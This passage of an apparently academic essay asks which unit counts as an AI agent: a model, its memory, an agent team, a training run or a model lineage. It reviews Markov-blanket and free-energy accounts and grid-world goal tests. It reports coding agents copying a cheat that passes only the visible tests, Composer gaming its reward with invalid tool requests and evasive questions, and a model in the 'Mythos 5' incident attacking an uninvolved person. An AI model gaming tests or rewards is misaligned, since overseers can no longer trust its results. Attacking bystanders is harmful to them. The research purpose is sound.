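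An auditor who had tested one agent by itself would have predicted the team's behaviour very badly. This doesn't show that the team is the real agent, because agents also cheated in several experiments without a team. When Vaid put a cheat from an earlier run into the file, 81 of 84 agents in one experiment copied it. With nothing in the file, one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests made 30 of 68 single agents cheat. So we can predict what an agent does from the text it reads, without knowing whether it has teammates. We'd expect this if each agent has its own blanket and the shared file is part of it.

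For the group to count as an agent, a group goal should predict something that the members' separate responses don't. For example, if somebody blocked the cheating members, the others might compensate. Vaid didn't test for anything like this. The spread of cheating through the networks looks more like a rumour than a plan, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How an agent responded to cheating also depended on its model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

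Two of the experiments help locate the habit. In both, an agent saw an accepted cheat, and the next problem started with an empty file. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, again compared with 32%. The habit therefore belonged mostly to the model together with its conversation, and very little of it passed into the notes. Compaction also replaces a conversation with a shorter text, so it might weaken such a habit too, though Vaid didn't test this.

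### Choosing a unit under each reading

On the instrumental reading, an auditor can choose a different unit for each question. The auditor needs the model and its context, including the shared file, to predict whether an agent will copy a cheat, but needs the network to predict how far the cheating will spread. A sensible rule is to take the smallest unit that predicts as well as any larger one. To find that unit, the auditor can experiment by clearing the conversation but keeping the notes, editing the summary, or replacing the model, and see whether the behaviour continues.

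This comes closer to a working test than blankets alone do, but its verdicts are easily overturned. A change in how the scaffold compacts its record could turn a system that pursues a task for days into one that loses the task from its record every hour, even with the same model inside. The auditor would have to repeat the test after every such change. Even careful interventions may narrow down the possible goals without identifying which one the system has, as the Mythos 5 incident shows.

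A realist, who holds that an agent's boundary is a fact about the world, has a better candidate for that boundary here than in a bare language model. The candidate is the sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. It stops a program from reaching certain files and networks, regardless of who is observing the program or how they model it. But the user can move this boundary by changing a setting, and it would be just as real around a program that sorts photographs, because a sandbox limits what a system can affect regardless of what the system is trying to achieve.

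The realist could instead accept that the model with its memory, the loop and the team are all agents, one inside another. Then there would be no single answer to which of them attacked the software project, and this view wouldn't help a company decide whether to retrain the model, rewrite the scaffold or break up the team. To single out one agent, the realist needs a premise that connects a boundary to a goal, and can't get it from the logs or the sandbox.

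## A training run

When a company retrains a model, it runs a separate program that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss or raise a reward. The weights respond to data, and in some kinds of training the model's behaviour also affects which data come next. The training run might therefore be an agent itself, distinct from the model it produces.

### Training on a fixed dataset

Most training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent. At step k, the program takes a small batch of examples b and calculates the loss f, which measures how badly the model does on them. It then moves the weights w a short way in the direction that reduces this loss fastest:

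wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇f(wₖ; bₖ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. In pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text, the loss is the average surprisal of the tokens. If a model has no hidden causes to estimate, its variational free energy equals the surprisal, so pretraining reduces free energy. It does so only by changing the model to fit the text, which is why Kulveit and colleagues compare training to perception.

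The dependencies form a simple graph:

- world → dataset → b₀, b₁, b₂, …
- wₖ → wₖ₊₁ ← bₖ

The world makes up the external states, the batches are the sensory states and the weights are the internal states. There are no active states, because the weights don't affect the batches. If an engineer changed a weight halfway through and restarted the program, it would read the same batches in the same order. The run is therefore inert in the classification that includes strange particles.

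Engineers watch the loss during a run, and if it suddenly jumps, they may go back to an earlier copy of the weights and skip some of the data. The displayed loss is then an active state, since it affects later batches through the engineers. So whether a pretraining run has actions depends on whether the modeller includes the engineers.

### Training on the model's own behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the current weights produce the behaviour that the program then scores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a case from the code editor Cursor, where a model called Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

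0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so suggesting pays when p is above 25%. Write x for the code on the screen, o for the model's output and r for the reward. The graph is now

- user → xₖ
- xₖ → oₖ ← wₖ
- oₖ → rₖ ← user
- wₖ, xₖ, oₖ, rₖ → wₖ₊₁

The user is external, the code and the reward are sensory, the output is active and the weights are internal. This assignment follows the Markov blanket rule about which states may influence which others.

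Suppose the model has a single weight θ and shows a suggestion with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The standard update adds to θ the product of η, the reward, and the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. At θ = 0, the model makes a suggestion half the time. An accepted suggestion raises θ by 0.375η, a rejected one lowers it by 0.125η, and showing nothing leaves it unchanged. If users accept 40% of suggestions, θ rises by 0.0375η per step on average. If they accept 15%, it falls by 0.025η. Only the suggestions shown provide evidence about what users want, so θ also determines how often the run gets that evidence.

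Given the starting weights, a complete log of code, outputs and rewards is a Markov blanket between the weights and the users. The latest entry alone is not a blanket, because the weights also reflect earlier entries. In a strange particle, active states affect internal states only through sensory states. The run is not a strange particle, because the weight update uses the output, an active state, directly.

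### A process that is meant to stop

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) requires a steady state in addition to a Markov blanket. A training run is a poor candidate for a steady state because it is meant to move the weights away from where they started and then end.

In some directions, the weights also move far too slowly to settle during training. If each update removes a millionth of the remaining distance to the best value, about 90% of the distance is left after 100,000 steps. Developers also change the update rule during training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then reset the learning rate, lengthened the context window eightfold and trained on 50 billion more tokens from a different mixture of text. They then trained the models on conversations, and after that on preferences between answers.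 The free energy principle usually assumes one fixed rule plus noise, but this training run used at least four rules.

The weights reach a steady state when the program stops, but only in the sense that any unchanging file on a disk is in one. If we inferred the run's preferences from the states it occupies in the long term, we would conclude that it prefers the state in which training has ended. Analyzing whole histories avoids the need for a steady state, but knowing the path a run typically takes doesn't tell us how it would respond to a new kind of disturbance.

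### Gradient descent as free energy minimisation

Several researchers have nevertheless found steady states in training by holding the learning rate fixed and waiting. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, assume that the weights have a unique steady-state distribution. With ρ for the distribution of the weights at a given time, they show that training steadily reduces

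F(ρ) = ⟨Φ(w)⟩ − (η/2B) H(ρ)

Here B is the number of examples in a batch, H is the entropy of the distribution and Φ is a kind of potential. Φ is low at the weights that the run visits most often.

Φ equals the loss only if the noise from random batches is equally strong in every direction. In the small image-recognition networks that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise was confined to roughly 1% of the possible directions. The places where the weights spend most time therefore need not be minima of the loss, so inferring the run's goal from those places would give the wrong function. Chaudhari and Soatto also followed one small network through 100,000 passes over its data and found slow cycles in the weights, which are the circulation that breaks blankets at a single instant.

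*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) applies the thermodynamic formula for free energy, F = U − TS, to training. U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. Suppose the weights could settle in a narrow valley with loss 0.1 and entropy 1, or a wide one with loss 0.3 and entropy 3. The narrow valley has the lower free energy until T reaches 0.1, after which the wide one does. This would explain why training at a high learning rate levels off before reaching the lowest loss.

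They trained image-recognition networks for 1.6 million steps at various fixed learning rates. For each rate, they looked for a temperature at which the observed loss and entropy gave the lowest free energy. These temperatures rose with the learning rate in networks too small to fit all the training images. In a larger network trained at low rates, the loss and entropy kept falling and never stabilised, so the method didn't apply. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) proves related results for networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weights, again at a steady state with fixed settings. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, extends a similar account to language models, but with equally strong noise in all directions, which contradicts Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements.

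None of this makes the run an agent. Aguilera and colleagues distinguish a system that literally descends a free-energy gradient from one whose average motion only looks that way. Training is unusual in that the computer does calculate a gradient, but it is the gradient of the loss on one batch. The free energies in these theorems belong to a distribution over weights, across many steps or many runs. No run stores that distribution, and the distribution doesn't estimate anything outside the run. Chaudhari and Soatto's quantity also measures how far the distribution is from its steady state, and such measures fall even in systems that aren't agents, such as ink spreading through a glass of water.

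### Natural selection as inference

Another literature treats evolution in the same way. Suppose two variants are equally common and one leaves three times as many offspring as the other. It will make up 75% of the next generation. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a hypothesis that starts at 50% and predicts the evidence three times as well as its rival. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) builds on this similarity and concludes that "everything that can change will change to minimize free energy". If the principle applies that widely, it can't distinguish agents from other things that change.

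*Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) derives selection as a choice between models and supports the derivation with simulated evolution, in which networks that estimated sums more accurately reproduced more. The modellers chose accuracy as the measure of fitness, much as developers choose what to reward.

Friston, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*, connect two timescales, evolution and the lifetime of an organism. An organism's genes change slowly and specify a model of its surroundings, which the organism uses to perceive and act. If a genotype is as probable as the life it leads to, evolution descends a free energy accumulated over lifetimes. They suggest that optimising the weights of a neural network could be another example, with the weights in place of the genes.

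They acknowledge that they assume an evolutionary steady state and did not examine when the condition on genotypes holds. That condition looks doubtful for reinforcement learning. If a model finds a very unusual solution that scores well, the update changes the weights to make that solution more likely because of its score, regardless of how typical it was. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro go further and argue that language models evolve rather than learn. But an ordinary run has one set of weights and calculates which way to change them, whereas evolution needs a population of variants. Training twenty models and keeping the best is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is.

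### Whose goal the reward is

Developers at Cursor want Composer, their coding agent, to write code that programmers will keep. They can't put this goal into the update rule, so they use a reward that approximates it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases during training in which the reward diverged from the goal.

The training program originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool. The model began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that the share of responses containing edits was falling, the developers changed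 the reward again. Training had optimised the reward as written, so the model's goal, if it had one, was not the developers' goal.

We can disturb the run to test whether calling the reward its goal does more than describe it. If users' tastes change, the weights adjust to the new tastes, as we would expect if the reward were the goal. But if a bug reversed the sign of every update, the reward would fall and nothing in the update rule would correct it. Treating the reward as the goal also leads to bad predictions when the model has almost stopped trying something. In the one-weight example, if users would now accept every suggestion but the model makes one only once in a thousand opportunities, the average update is 250 times smaller than when it suggests half the time. The update rule predicts this slow change, whereas we would expect a run with reward as its goal to take the easily available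 reward.

The trained model may have yet another goal, or none. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the model is separate from the process that trained it and need not share that process's objective. Imagine two versions of Tab that made identical suggestions throughout training. One estimates whether the user will accept, while the other relies on some feature of the code that happened to correlate with acceptance. They received the same reward, but they may behave differently for a programmer using an unfamiliar language. Composer's clarifying questions also don't show that it wanted to avoid a penalty. Jackson and colleagues describe it as recognising that it wouldn't be punished, but a reinforced habit of asking questions would have reduced the number of edits just as well.

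### Three ways for deployment to reach training

Even pretraining could have actions if we follow a series of models over several years, because what one model writes may end up in the data for the next. This was the slow loop behind the dispute over whether language models are passive. Kulveit and colleagues expected it to tighten in three ways, which they listed from loosest to tightest:

1. People publish a model's outputs on the internet, and developers train the next generation on them.
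2. Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses serving directly as the training signal.

There is now plenty of AI-written text to feed the first loop. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and, after correcting for detection errors, estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the most widely linked sites. These figures describe the web, not any company's training data, from which developers may filter such text.

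Tice and colleagues show that text of this kind can change a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave them questions with two possible answers, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, that fell to 9%, and it fell from 40% to 6% on questions that none of the documents covered. After further training on conversations, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the figures were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained on those documents. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on the uncovered questions. After the further training, the model trained on them behaved better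 than the ordinary one.

Other language models wrote these documents, so the outputs of some models shaped the behaviour of another. But researchers commissioned 15 million of them for this purpose. The experiment therefore shows that the first route can carry behaviour from one generation to the next, but not how much it does so when nobody arranges it.

There is less evidence for the second route. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers trained on static datasets or paid people to label data, and released new models every few months. They described Tab as an exception, and it is closer to the third route. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

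Composer has a similar loop. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle takes about five hours and involves collecting billions of tokens from user sessions, turning users' responses into rewards, updating all the weights and testing the result before release. Compared with the earlier version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The cycle is far shorter than the yearly one that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2023, though learning is not quite continuous because the weights stay fixed between releases.

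They also predicted that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions. The Cursor models don't test this, because their loop uses reward. There is also reason to doubt the prediction for the first route. For example, a model might publish a daily forecast of whether topic A or topic B will dominate the news. If it names A, A dominates with probability 0.6, and if it names B, B dominates with probability 0.9. A model that starts by naming A will train on news in which A usually dominates, so it will keep naming A. Naming B would make the news easier to predict, but ordinary pretraining compares predictions with text that already exists and doesn't reward earlier outputs for making that text predictable. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct forecasts would favour B, provided the model sometimes tried it.

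### A lineage of models as one agent

Kulveit and colleagues add that the loop can close across generations only if successive models are similar enough, and capable enough, to "self-identify" with one another. They refer to an earlier discussion of "the GPT lineage" as an agent. In such a lineage, each generation's weights would be internal states, its published outputs active states, and the next training set sensory states. The internet would be external and also serve as the lineage's memory.

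Whether a lineage of models has a single Markov blanket depends on what each generation inherits from the last. Each Composer release starts from the previous one's weights, so something internal persists. If developers instead start a new model from random weights, the old weights can affect the new ones only through published text and the developers' decisions. Given a full record of both, the two sets of weights are independent, so each generation has its own blanket.

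Ancestry is also hard to trace. The AI text on the web comes from many companies' models, and Tice and colleagues used six models to write their documents, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. If learning from a model's text makes the learner its descendant, their small model belongs to all of these lineages. Friston and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about evolution. They define a population by which things influence one another, so it could range "from macromolecules to marmosets". A lineage of language models defined that way might include its developers and users.

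A better test would be whether a goal of the lineage predicts something that the separate models' training does not. For example, if developers filtered a model's text out of the next dataset, later models might write more of the kinds of text the filter had missed. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Visokay and colleagues looked for that kind of compensation.

### Verdicts on the run

On the instrumental reading, treating a reinforcement learning run as an agent that wants reward can be useful. Engineers who asked how Composer could avoid bad scores without writing better code might have anticipated the broken tool requests. The description stops being useful where the update rule gives better predictions, as it does when the model has stopped exploring. It adds almost nothing for pretraining on a fixed dataset, because there are no actions to predict. Whichever description works for the run,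 an auditor still has to test the finished model separately.

A realist can find an exact Markov blanket around a training run by logging its data, but a program that averages temperatures has one too. The steady-state assumption, which would let the realist treat the run's habits as preferences, fails for ordinary training. The realist must also decide whether the engineers are part of the agent. An agent that includes them can notice and repair a flawed reward, but its goals are largely the company's. Without the engineers, the remaining system will follow any reward they give it, including one they wrote by mistake.

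## A mouse and a language model in grid worlds, tested for goals directly

An auditor who finds a Markov blanket still has to find out what goal, if any, the system inside it is pursuing. Several research groups instead test for goals directly, often in grid worlds, which are small simulated boards on which something moves from square to square.

### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

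Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its position afterwards (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

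pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore always choose right.

Watching it do so tells us almost nothing, because a mouse that turns right out of habit would leave the same record. The choice never varies, so it is also statistically independent of everything else, and any search for a blanket around it would succeed trivially. To tell the two mice apart, an experimenter has to change how the choice leads to the cheese, and then run enough trials for the mouse to learn about the change. Four experiments are enough here:

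1. Move the cheese, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Choosing right now succeeds with probability 0.30, and a mouse that wants cheese switches to the left.
2. Put the cheese back and change the ice, so that p falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse now usually slides the wrong way, and again it switches.
3. Hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and then change the ice. The mouse has no reason to respond.
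4. Carry the mouse to a random square, whatever it chooses, and then move the cheese. Again it has no reason to respond.

The first two experiments show that the mouse adapts. The third shows that it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese, since it ignores the ice once position and cheese are unconnected. The fourth shows that it responds to the cheese only because its own choice can affect whether it gets any. From these results, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels D as a decision and U as the utility it serves. The habitual mouse turns right in all four experiments, so the algorithm identifies no agent.

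Kenton and colleagues prove that their method gives the correct diagram under certain assumptions. The most demanding are that the agent finds the best policy after every change, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Experiments on a real mouse or language model will meet these assumptions only roughly.

### One model, tested three ways

Suppose a language model moves a piece around a grid by writing UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, and an engineer secretly swaps the effects of UP and DOWN. The result of the causal test then depends on how much of the system we include.

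If the model's weights are frozen and it sees only the current grid, it will keep writing UP whenever the goal is above the piece, and the piece will keep moving away from the goal. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the policy alone is not an agent, because it stops adapting to changes in what its actions do once training has ended. A thermostat fails in the same way if someone replaces its heater with a cooler. So would a guided torpedo if its rudder were reversed, even if it had followed the ship's every turn before the reversal.

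Now suppose that the prompt also contains a record of earlier moves and their results. A capable model should notice that UP moves the piece down, and write DOWN instead. Its weights are the same as before, but whether its policy has changed depends on how we define the policy. It has changed if the policy is the rule that turns the current grid into a move, but not if it is the rule that turns the whole prompt into a move, because then the record is just another input. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the mouse supports the first definition, since they let it learn from earlier trials and then examine how it chooses within a single trial. They also count people as agents partly because we can tell people that the consequences of their actions have changed, and we can tell a language model the same thing in its prompt. Whether a frozen model counts as an agent therefore depends on whether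 its record is part of the agent, which is the problem that the shared memory file posed for blankets.

Finally, take the model together with its training. If developers retrain it in the altered world, the new weights will favour DOWN, so the combined system adapts. Kenton and colleagues accordingly count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, and a thermostat together with its designers as another. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. (By contrast, an algorithm based on Biehl and Virgo's definition, which interprets a machine as solving a decision problem, would ignore how the machine came about.)

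Including the creation process makes some unlikely systems count as agents. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning program with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Their algorithm labels the critic an agent whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions. By the same reasoning, a program that fits a straight line to data is an agent, because it would draw a different line if its error were scored differently. Ordinary pretraining would qualify too, even though its weights don't influence the data that come next.

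The test can also show what a system ignores. In replays of the Mythos 5 hacking incident, evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not stop the model from attacking. By the causal standard, this suggests that avoiding harm to that person was not one of the model's reasons for acting as it did in that setting.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us to predict what it does. Their measure compares two predictions of each action, one from a supposed goal and one from pure chance:

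score = average of [ln P(action | goal) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible actions. A goal alone doesn't determine these probabilities, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the agent could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, and they then use whichever of these fits the actual behaviour best.

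In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the measure detects consistent avoidance as readily as consistent pursuit. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

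The control box from earlier also scores 0.19 for the goal of cooling when the reading is hot, although a two-entry table predicts its controller equally well. The measure compares a goal only with chance, so a high score doesn't show that we need the goal to explain the behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They calculated the best policy for a goal of one square and then for larger goals. The score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, although each policy was the best possible for its goal. More policies reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When they searched a wide range of possible goals for the one with the highest score, that score stayed between 32 and 36 whatever the size of the target. Because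 the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, a narrower goal predicted its path better than its real goal did, and an auditor who took the highest-scoring goal as the agent's own would have been wrong.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that makes no random choices gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we would therefore learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes. If a system is strongly directed towards something that nobody thought to record, its score will be misleadingly low.

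Two of this group, MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and the later paper criticises the earlier one. The causal test requires someone to mark certain variables as "mechanisms", as p and q are in the first mouse example. Without those marks, the algorithm finds no agent in the same system. The score needs no such marks, but it applies only to the conditions in which the behaviour occurred. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring the score under interventions might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

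### Trying and being able

A system may miss a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell these apart by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

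In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The researchers separately test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, that the model's accuracy would allow 17, and that its actual towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its accuracy allows.

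In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all much weaker than current ones. Most performed worse than their abilities allowed, usually because they stopped measuring too soon. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Encouraging the model to "really go for it" helped a little.

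The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of a model. But it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model could then score poorly on the tower because it was pursuing a different goal well.

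### A language model in a maze

Hidden goals and limited ability are both reasons to look inside the model as well. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They drew each maze as text, with one token per square, and asked the model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The model could always see the whole maze.

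The mazes ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from open floors to dense walls. Arghal and colleagues made ten mazes for each of 30 combinations of size and density and ran the model ten times on each maze. A run failed if it took more than one and a half times the minimum number of steps. The model nearly always chose the best available move in small or open mazes, but about a third of its moves in the densest mazes were suboptimal.

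They then reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or exchanged the start and the goal, all of which left its difficulty unchanged. No transformation made a statistically significant difference to how often the model succeeded or chose the best move. For rotation, the p-values were 0.31 for success and 0.84 for the choice of moves. A model with a habit of moving up and to the right would have done worse in some of the transformed mazes, so this result favours pursuit of the goal over a simple directional habit as the explanation. This is a weaker test than changing what the moves do, because UP still meant up in every maze.

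Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the shortest route, 75% were towards the key. In a third design, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked the key up in 67% of runs.

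The detours are more informative than the successes. With only the first design, we could explain the model's behaviour by a wish to reach the goal, a wish to collect keys and then reach the goal, or a habit of approaching keys. Removing the door rules out the first as a complete explanation. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. They could separate the effect of the training text from that of the prompt by giving the object another name, such as "spoon".

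### The map in the activations

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's activations. They gave a probe the coordinates of a square and the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe then classified the square as a wall, open floor, the goal or the piece the model was moving.

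A probe that could combine the activations in complicated ways was right about 70% of the time, while one limited to a weighted sum was right only 39% of the time on mazes 11 squares across. The resulting maps were blurred. They almost always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but they also marked several of its neighbours, and they showed walls inaccurately. Even in the largest mazes, the probe's best guess for the position of the goal or the piece was on average less than two steps off. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

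A blurred map could explain some of the mistakes, in which case the model could still be pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map the probe decoded. But two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a fair number of wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map. The reverse comparison supports the explanation less, because at least 61% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. At every maze size, the real maze predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did.

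Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. Before the model had reasoned, the probe got the first move right 42% of the time and the first five all right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing five in a row. After reasoning, its accuracy on the first move rose to 66%, but its accuracy on longer sequences fell. Paths through a maze contain straight stretches, so a probe can easily beat guessing by repeating a direction. Still, the activations clearly contain some information about where the model will go.

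Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by taking activations from a run in which the goal or the piece was somewhere else and copying them into the original run. If the copied activations carried the model's map of the maze, its next move should have changed. The move never changed in 456 attempts at copying a single layer, but it always changed when they copied all the layers at once. However, replacing every layer's activations for the text of the maze is much like showing the model a different maze. Other researchers have replaced internal representations alone in small transformers, but Arghal and colleagues did not manage to do this with the map, so it may be a by-product that plays little part in choosing the move.

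Arghal and colleagues had also planned to hide parts of the maze so that the model would have to explore. They dropped this plan because GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also kept revisiting the same places. The researchers could not tell whether a model that did this had stopped pursuing the goal or was bad at mazes.

### Can goals be measured at all?

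Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test measures an objective property of a system. Some of their objections concern odd cases. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and wandering looks the same as searching. If the grid contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, any behaviour is a perfect way to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can handle both cases by giving a score of zero, because when every policy achieves the same utility, the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how we set up the problem, for instance whether we treat different routes into the black hole as different outcomes.

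Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It might want to eat it now, to stop being hungry, or to keep it from another mouse. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals, for example by offering a different cheese, but the list of possible goals is endless. In practice an auditor only needs to separate goals that would lead to importantly different behaviour, such as wanting to complete a task and wanting to complete it within the rules. But the tests don't help the auditor think of those differences in the first place.

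They also point out that a goal may lie partly outside the system that has it. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese internally. Its goal would then depend on what is yellow in its surroundings, and a perfect reading of its brain would not reveal that it was after cheese. An experimenter could put yellow plastic in the maze to see whether the mouse goes for it. If it does, we might say that it never wanted cheese, or that it wanted cheese and was fooled. We would make the same predictions about plastic under either description, and the two differ only in whether we count the usual link between yellow and cheese as part of the goal.

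Goals are also harder to identify when two mice compete for the same cheese and move at the same time, because each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Methods exist for analysing such situations, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This difficulty applies to deployed AI systems because they constantly interact with people and with one another.

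Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that the goal can't be recognised from the weights, although they admit that the classifier may be at fault. Arghal and colleagues had an easier problem, since they read activations instead of weights and trained their probes on the same model that they tested.

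The general conclusion seems too strong for the causal test. Once we have settled on the variables, an experiment can show whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves, and two laboratories should get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system is easier to defend. They recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what the goals are. They concede that people will use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

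In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on how precisely anyone could predict its behaviour in a new environment from observed behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues summarise the result as saying that differences between the agent's model and the real environment, and changes in the environment, strictly limit what we can infer about goals. The thermostat whose behaviour fits two opposite goals is a simple case. Each new experiment rules out some possibilities, but a deployed system will meet conditions that no experiment included. Auditors could narrow the predictions further if they could read the agent's model of the world directly, which is a good reason to keep improving the probes.

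### Who decides what counts as the agent

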